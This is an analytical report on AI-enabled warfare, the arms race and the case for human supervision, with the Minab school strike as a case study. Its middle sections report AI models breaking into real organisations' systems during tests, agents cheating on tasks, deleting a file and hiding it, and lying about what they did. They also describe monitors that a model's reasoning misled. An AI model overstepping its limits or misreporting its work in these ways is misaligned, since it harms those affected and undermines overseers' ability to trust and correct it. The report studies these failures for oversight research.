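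An expensive gesture, such as scrapping a fleet of bombers, doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive state would make the same gesture. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it builds its lead. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits, where the leader hands over valuable assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. The deposit would have to be enormous, though, and massive economic growth could make it look trivial.

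The most convincing promise would be one the state could not break. Developers might build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or fit chips with mechanisms that prevent certain uses. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and the chip technology may take several more years to develop. Rivals would also need to check that no secret model without these limits existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons might help with ordinary science that leads to them, or help build a successor without the restriction.

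Restraint becomes more realistic if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 70 per cent chance that it would then use it. The combined risk is 21 per cent. If the rival would attack once the risk reached 20 per cent, modest reassurance that lowered the last figure from 70 to 50 per cent would cut the risk to 15 per cent and prevent a war. Regular diplomacy, published rules for how AI systems should behave and legal limits on their use might together provide that reassurance, although none would be enough alone.

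### Where the race cuts supervision

Developers racing for a lead can save time by testing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving some testers days to check new models instead of the months they once had, and that people close to the process blamed competition. Even careful outside reviewers now struggle to keep up. When METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, the company had already built at least two newer ones. AISI warns that faster research could outpace developers' ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards.

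The race also limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic's redactions protected it from competitors, but they also kept the public from judging METR's conclusions about risk.

People inside the companies are handing more of their work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Claude writes much of this code, and engineers direct and review it. If an engineer used to spend four hours a day on 100 lines, covering 800 lines in the same time would cut the time per line from 144 seconds to 18.

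Delegation now extends beyond writing code. Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work, The Decoder reports. OpenAI has let GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, with fairly loose instructions. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the loop, because the first to automate research could gain a decisive advantage. But Epoch AI's test shows that removing people is risky at this stage, since researchers had to check every result because the models' write-ups were misleading.

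Commitments to pause are also hard to keep in a race, because a company that stops alone falls behind. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Leading developers now discuss limits that several of them would adopt. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

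A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't cover the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much better AI researcher. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and report incidents. In the race model, more information about rivals makes things worse, but developers can't keep to a common limit for long unless they can see that the others are doing the same.

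## The arguments for and against human supervision

Companies and armed forces can often move faster by taking people out of decisions. What they lose depends on what those people contributed. Supporters of supervision think people catch errors, answer for the result, keep public power open to challenge and can refuse unlawful orders. Opponents reply that people are slow, get tired and are sometimes cruel, and that an army that waits for them will lose to one that doesn't. Some of these claims are about AI as it is in 2026, while others would hold even if AI became more accurate than people.

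### Errors and overstepped limits

The most practical argument for human supervision is that AI systems sometimes cause harm that nobody intended, and a person who checks their work can prevent some of it. There is now good evidence that such harm happens.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first blamed operational failures, because the models had regularly written that what they saw was simulated. After looking more closely, it concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

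One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most, because in reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, so these were failures of judgement more than disobedience.

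OpenAI has also reported models entering real organisations' systems during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Semafor reports that in a separate British government test, a Claude model lied to real people about what it had done.

All these tests asked models to attack something, so they are weak evidence about ordinary office work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is more relevant because it measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The table shows some of the results, including those in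 Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Even at the best rate, 0.8 per cent, an agent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming each task is independent.

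A sceptic could accept all this and still see human supervision as a temporary fix. Buyers can choose a more reliable model, and models are improving. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer Claude models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. AI can also check AI on a scale that people cannot. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At a minute each, that review would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

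The weakness in this objection is that nobody can yet tell when it would be safe to stop supervising. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and its first AI-assisted search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's trials. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. UK AISI, which also uses an AI monitor to count cheating, treats its totals as lower bounds for a similar reason.

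Checking only finished work may not be enough either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A supervisor of such a group would need to be able to isolate or stop agents as well as reject bad results.

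### Someone to answer for the result

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro, 2026) quotes an IBM training manual as saying that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". Philosophers have developed this thought into the idea of a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn will do things people could neither control nor foresee, and that people cannot fairly be blamed for those things.

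Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is unethical if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises this conclusion. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. Its programmers didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the mistake. The commander launched a weapon that had passed its tests. The drone is not a moral agent, so punishing it makes no sense.

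This argument has a legal version based on the laws of war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target combatants and military objects, not civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

A machine might become very good at distinguishing military targets from civilians, but proportionality is harder to automate. Suppose five civilians are on a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross. A commander may lawfully decide to destroy the bridge. If the column has turned back, the same five deaths could be excessive. Software might count the people more accurately than an officer could, but the bridge's value depends on the campaign plan, and there is no agreed formula for weighing that value against lives. A person who makes this judgement can also explain it to a court.

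Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, doesn't think autonomous weapons inherently violate the laws of war, but he considers them so different from earlier weapons that he recommends also requiring meaningful human control. His position is more modest than Sparrow's, and it implies that existing law has a gap.

One argument against requiring human supervision is that someone can be held responsible without it. Commanders already answer for weapons they cannot control after firing, such as artillery shells. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can still be blamed, because they could have left it switched off.

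How well this works depends on what the commander knew. If tests show that a drone mistakes ambulances for military lorries in one attack in 200, a commander who launches it near a hospital accepts a known risk, and a court can ask whether that was reasonable. If the drone fails in a way its developer didn't foresee, the commander knew only that something might go wrong. Better testing therefore narrows the responsibility gap, but the 2026 incidents suggest the gap won't close soon.

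Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily close the gap in responsibility. *Meaningful human command* (2023) gives three usual conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on one's intentions. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target may lack the last two. The officer can then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The paper proposes that commanders set directives in advance, when they have time to think. This resembles the British position in 2013, which the campaign group Article 36 rejected, arguing that people set some limits for any weapon.

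### The power to refuse

Soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders limit what a leader can do. Accounts of AI-enabled coups emphasize this check because machines that always obey would remove it. Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Beyond Belief* that authoritarian governments will want autonomous weapons partly because their own soldiers might one day turn against them.

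But soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders. In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few refused to shoot. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some villagers and helped get the villagers out. A military court later convicted only one officer. If human conscience and accountability work this way in practice, it isn't obvious that keeping people involved offers much protection.

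Even rare refusals can matter, since Thompson and his two crewmen saved lives. The record of obedience also leaves out orders that leaders never gave because they expected too many people to refuse. Nobody can count these orders, so it is hard to say how much the risk of refusal restrains leaders. It probably restrains them least when the targets are a foreign population that soldiers already fear or hate, and more when soldiers would have to fire on their own neighbours.

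AI might strengthen this check. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical "Thompson drone" that could tell soldiers during an assault that the people in front of them are civilians. Developers could also train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more consistently than a frightened 19-year-old soldier. However, copies of one model tend to make the same decisions, while soldiers each decide for themselves. A leader who controls the training can therefore remove the refusal from 1,000 drones at once. A government can also buy a different model, and two American judges have already treated a model's possible refusal to work as a security risk.

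This argument requires more human supervisors than the argument about responsibility does. One officer supervising 1,000 drones may be enough to give a court someone to question, but a leader would then need only that officer to obey.

### Consent and explanation

A government that starts a war, detains someone or stops a pension owes the people affected its reasons. Those people need a way to dispute the reasons before someone who can change the decision, and voters need to be able to remove whoever is in charge. Software can recommend a war or calculate a pension, but voters cannot remove it in an election, and it may be unable to give a reason that a citizen could contest.

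In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) argue that armed forces should authorise systems for combat if the systems can explain their reasoning clearly. They also warn that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. An official who would hesitate to call a family dangerous may find it easier to accept a computer's risk score of 0.87 for that family.

Human governments often fail this standard too. Cabinets plan wars in secret, and ministers sometimes make up their reasons afterwards. An AI system could record every step, which might give a court more evidence than an official's memory would.

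A record of an AI system's reasons is useful only if those reasons are the real ones. In July, Anthropic relied on what Claude had written about being in a simulation, and it later admitted that it should have been more careful. People give false reasons too, but a parliamentary committee can compare a minister's account with those of colleagues, and perjury is a crime. Researchers may eventually be able to check a model's stated reasons just as well, but for now a fluent explanation from an AI system isn't strong evidence of why it did something.

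Consent to a war also depends on who is put at risk. A president who sends 10,000 soldiers abroad has to justify the decision to their families, a pressure that sending drones instead would remove. Critics have long worried that governments will use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, and more accurate weapons could increase the temptation.

The legitimacy argument is mainly about supervision of whole programmes, whereas the arguments about error and responsibility usually concern single decisions. The legitimacy argument doesn't require a person to approve every shot, provided that a legislature has knowingly accepted that weapons will fire without such approval.

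### The case for greater autonomy

Hill and Gerras think keeping a human in the loop will be impossible in a high-intensity war. They quote Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." At a government symposium in February 2024, the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore", according to The Washington Times (2024).

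Their argument concerns the number of recommendations as well as reaction time. Suppose a system makes 600 recommendations an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. After an hour, the officer has checked 30 and 570 are waiting, many of them out of date. In an earlier essay, Hill and Gerras predict that officers will cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper checks or changing the system's settings without permission. They cite a user of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, who described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". On this view, human supervision slows decisions without giving people real control over them.

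Jamming is another problem for drones that need a person's approval, because it can cut their link to the operator. In Libya in 2020, forces used Turkish drones that a UN report described as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, according to The Signal's *Terminators* (2025). That describes how the drones were set up and doesn't establish that any of them killed someone without an operator's involvement. But it shows that letting drones attack without a link was already attractive before the current generation of AI.

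The moral case for autonomous weapons comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in the 2000s that robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot out of fear, but a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain. It also won't take revenge for a friend's death. If such robots would kill fewer civilians, refusing to build them could be the less humane choice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* notes that some people think developing them might even be a moral duty.

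Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro describe how drone pilots, though far from the fighting, still suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to errors. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately and understands it rationally.

Experience may improve commanders' judgment less than they think. War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay in Hill and Gerras's series, uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for trusting expert intuition: a fairly predictable environment, repeated practice and prompt feedback. A firefighter may have all three, but a general may command in only one major war, learn months later whether a decision was right, and face a different enemy in any later war.

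Finally, a rival may not show the same restraint. Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to develop autonomous weapons because their working-age populations are shrinking, their rulers distrust their own armed forces, and both countries fear an American lead. They argue that if the United States did not develop them too, it could end up with weaker forces and less influence over any later arms control agreement.

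This is a serious case, but some of its arguments apply more widely than others. The speed argument is strong when a ship is under missile attack, but weak when the target is a factory that will still be there tomorrow. In the war in Iran, fewer than a third of the targets appeared after aircraft had taken off. The backlog of 570 recommendations is also partly a choice, since an army could hire more reviewers or ask the system for fewer targets. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* argues that designers should treat the human role as a core principle and build systems that people can audit and interrupt. Matthew Fecteau, an American army officer, likewise wants military doctrine to put human judgement above AI recommendations, however fast they arrive.

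Arkin's argument depends on robots that armies would first have to build and test. A robot feels no desire for revenge, but it may obey a commander who wants it. An angry soldier may commit one atrocity, while a flaw in a robot's model could cause the same mistake in every copy.

The argument about rivals assumes that removing people makes an army more effective. That may be true of drones under heavy jamming, but an unsupervised system that hits the wrong targets wastes ammunition and may attack its own side. Rivals face the same risks. Hill and Gerras accept that the matter needs evidence, and propose testing AI in demanding simulated battles against the best human experts and giving up if it still fails after a long and expensive effort. That is a sensible standard, although Anthropic's experience suggests that passing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations the testers didn't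 think of.

### If AI became more accurate than people

Some arguments for supervision will stop applying as AI models improve. Military Strategy Magazine reports experiments with American army staff officers in which language models could not calculate reliably or truly reason about geography, and lacked long-term memory. These weaknesses are reasons not to let those models run a military headquarters, but newer models may already have overcome some of them.

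Even if an AI system eventually identifies targets more accurately than experts, a less accurate person can still catch some of its mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vehicles are civilian and the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so it marks two civilian vehicles and 882 military ones for attack. An officer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time then reviews the marked vehicles. If the two make their mistakes independently, the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked falls from 2 to 0.2, but the officer also rejects about 88 real targets.

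Rejecting one real target in ten may be acceptable in an attack on lorries, where a missed target can often be attacked another day. In missile defence, the same error rate could sink the ship. The officer's review also loses its benefit if the officer simply agrees with the machine or is misled by the same faulty data.

The responsibility argument still applies if autonomous weapons become more accurate than human-controlled ones, but following it could then mean more civilian deaths. Suppose a campaign under close human control would kill 50 civilians by mistake and an autonomous one would kill 20. Someone who insists on human control so that a person can answer for each death has to justify 30 more deaths. Heller distinguishes objections based on consequences, which better machines could overcome, from objections that it is wrong for a machine to make the decision at all. People who hold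 the second view might accept the extra deaths. Others would rather hold commanders responsible for where and when they use the system, and leave the individual shots to the machine.

The main arguments for autonomy would still apply if AI improved. People would still be slow and get tired, and enemies would still jam radios. If machines also became more accurate, the case for autonomy would grow stronger wherever the aim of the attack is lawful.

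Greater accuracy does not prevent a weapon from being used unlawfully. If a president orders drones to fire on a peaceful crowd, a more accurate drone only makes the order easier to carry out. As weapons improve, there is therefore a stronger case for keeping people who can refuse such orders, and for ensuring that the public can find out what its government has ordered.

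## How well human supervisors perform

People with the power to refuse can protect others only if they notice that something is wrong. Suppose an officer has to check whether a building on a target list is really a barracks. The officer needs information from outside the record behind the recommendation, such as a recent satellite photograph, and enough time to study it. The officer also needs the skill to tell a barracks from a school, the authority to take the building off the list, and a commander who won't punish anyone for doing so. One missing condition can make the others useless. For example, a skilled officer with enough time could still approve a school as a target if the only photograph was taken before the school was built.

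Sarah Sterz and colleagues give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), but add that supervisors must also want to catch errors. Someone who meets every other requirement may still mainly want to clear the queue before going home.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make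 military staff who know little about AI more prone to automation bias. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so officers in a war may behave differently.

Longer training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training on AI. Half could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but those who saw the faulty version scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and the faulty advice contained errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

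Time pressure may make wrong AI advice more harmful. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying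 birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

Those two cases fit the general pattern, in which combining people with AI tended to help when people were better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who is worse than the AI at a task is often also bad at telling which of its answers are wrong. Human analysts used to be better than Maven. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, they identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. If newer models have overtaken the analysts, a human check could make identification less accurate.

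A US Air Force experiment in 2025, called DASH-3, suggests that this may already be happening in some kinds of planning. Battle managers took about 19 minutes to propose solutions to a tactical problem, and judges considered 48 per cent of their proposals workable. The best software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of its proposals were workable. However, the experiment measured how well people make plans, not how well they catch the software's mistakes. It would be useful to know whether officers whose own plans are unworkable about half the time can spot the software's unworkable plans.

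An average accuracy score can also undervalue supervision, because it usually counts a wrongly spared lorry as heavily as an attack on an ambulance.

Supervisors also find it harder to spot errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Suppose the same rates apply to an officer who reviews 1,000 recommendations. If 100 are wrong, the officer misses 16. If a better model makes 10 mistakes, the officer misses three. Fewer errors get through, so the better model is still worth having, but the officer catches 70 per cent of the model's errors instead of 84 per cent.

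An American Patriot missile crew showed several of these weaknesses on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when it shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The system had classified the plane as a missile aimed at radars, and a person approved the launch. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

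### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules that require human supervision can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the rules therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025).

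Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores claimants for fraud, and the software wrongly accuses one honest person in 20. The agency might struggle to defend buying it without a human reviewer, but with one it can promise that an official makes every decision. If the official agrees with the software almost every time, the false accusations continue and the official gets the blame. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can supervise it as planned. The public would then have a chance to approve or reject it.

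Kandikatla and Radeljić in effect blame badly designed supervision. They would match the type of supervision to the risk, train supervisors rigorously, and give them enough independence to challenge the software. Their scheme seems sensible, but they only illustrate it with examples such as bank loans and patient scheduling, and do not test whether it helps people catch more errors. Bad advice still misled Qazi's doctors, who had training and were completely free to disagree.

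Another reply is that a weak check may be better than none. A tired official may miss subtle mistakes but still notice that the software has accused a dead person of working. If an agency could no longer cite human review as a safeguard, it might also drop the reviewer and keep the algorithm. This reply justifies having a reviewer, but it doesn't answer Green's main complaint, which is that agencies use the reviewer as evidence that the software is safe.

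Institutional oversight can fail because nobody acts on its findings. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found long-standing deficiencies in the military's system for recording targets. The replacement was still years behind schedule in 2026, when an error in the target records contributed to one of the worst attacks on civilians in the war with Iran.

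### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026) says the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had since moved. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles worked as planned and the mistake was in choosing the target.

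The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to preliminary Pentagon findings reported by Defense One (2026). Officers at CENTCOM drew up the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

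At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry.

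Having several people review the same outdated record is little better than having one person review it. If three reviewers work from different evidence and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing an error, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same entry, which wrongly lists a school as a military facility, they will probably all make the same mistake.

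The software did apparently warn that the intelligence was old. Three people told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to verify the intelligence again, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the supervisors had a reason and the means to look more closely, but they lacked the time, or at least believed they did.

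Maven then put the site on the list of places it recommended attacking on the first day. This account comes from Bloomberg, which cited people involved in the internal review. They also said some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes.

Another check, called target vetting, was optional. Analysts use it to test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone began formally vetting this one.

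The military had cut most of the staff who were most likely to ask about a school. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that the Pentagon's central office for this work fell from 40 people to nine during 2025. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the attack, and linked this partly to the cuts.

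Finally, American policy required a person to approve the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. A person therefore probably did approve the attack, but may have had no evidence against the target except an alert about old data.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the conduct reckless rather than merely negligent, because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Unlike the other accounts, The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. This is compatible with the outdated record, but it would mean that the database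 was not the only source that needed checking. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

### Whether people or AI were to blame

Early reports mostly blamed people. In March, Albergotti cited former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades, and that those analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They doubted that AI would have made this mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The legal researcher Marta Bo, relying on press reports, wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*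 (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause.

Bloomberg's September account gives Maven a larger role, but it contradicts the earlier account less than the headlines suggest. According to both, the record was wrong before any software used it. Albergotti's sources mainly explained how the error arose, while Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it. An officer who trusts a recommendation too much is also making a human error, though one that wouldn't occur without the software.

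Neither account shows whether the school would have survived if planners had worked without Maven. The school was already in the database as a military site, so planners working more slowly might still have chosen it. But they might also have left it for a later day or had time to follow up the alerts. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the internal review than Albergotti's, so their account is somewhat more convincing, but they were anonymous and may have wanted to shift blame.

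The Pentagon's inquiry, the main official account of how the supervision failed, could settle much of this, but it had not been made public by 23 October. An American general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, senior officials reportedly planned to delay its release until after the November midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

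### How much time each target gets

One person who reviewed 500 targets a day without sleeping would have just under three minutes for each. The average in Iran was lower, at about 342 targets a day (13,000 in 38 days). The table also shows how many people working eight-hour shifts it would take to spend half an hour on each target.

| Pace | Time per target for one nonstop reviewer | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
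|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (average in Iran) | 4.2 minutes | 22 |
| 500 a day | 2.9 minutes | 32 |
| 1,000 a day (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 63 |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 3.6 seconds | 1,500 |

An army that can fly hundreds of sorties a day can clearly find the 63 analysts needed for proper checks at the pace of the war in Iran. Staffing those checks would be harder at the pace in the bottom row, which is not purely hypothetical. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which ran the Scarlet Dragon exercises, set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If its 20-person cell shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

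Advance planning helps even more than extra staff. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, which one analyst could do in about 63 working days before a war. Many of the first day's targets in Iran were fixed sites that planners had known about for years, so analysts could have checked the Minab school in advance, without taking time from urgent targets such as a missile launcher about to move.

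Early checks go out of date, however, because a building can become a school or a unit can leave its barracks. Spending five minutes on a fresh photograph of each of the 1,000 targets just before the attack would take another 83 hours, or one shift for 11 people. Albergotti's sources said American reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack and can ask for software that compares new images with old ones. Nobody outside the military knows whether they did so in Minab.

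Planning could not help much with the roughly 4,000 dynamic targets. They averaged 105 a day, so spending ten minutes on each would take about 18 hours of work a day, which three people could share. But such targets tend to arrive in bursts, and some will disappear within ten minutes.

Parallel reviewers also don't give more time to a commander who must personally approve every attack. At 1,000 targets a day, the commander has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts have checked them. The commander can delegate some approvals or look closely only at doubtful cases, but then depends on analysts to say which ones are doubtful.

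Armed forces that use AI to save labour may also lose the people who would have noticed a mistake. With 12-hour shifts and 1,000 targets a day, the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 people would have about 24 hours of staff time for each target, while a cell of 20 would have about 14 minutes. Much of the old work was copying and formatting, which can be dropped without harm, but some of it was people looking at the same building from different angles.

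### Israeli targeting systems in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, is another example of quick human approval, although much about it is disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the best-known account in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

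According to these officers, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices about two weeks into the war and found it about 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers treat its lists almost as orders, which led to the 20-second reviews. Officers mostly used these to confirm that the target was a man. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, that would be 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male could not catch the errors involving men, whom Lavender typically marked because they behaved like a militant or had the same name as one.

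The sample was a reasonable way to measure the system's error rate, but it could not show which individuals the system had wrongly identified. More careful reviews would have been possible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take almost 6,200 hours, which 26 people could finish in 30 eight-hour days. If the officers' account is correct, the reviews were short mainly because of a choice about how to use people's time.

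The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli rules. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

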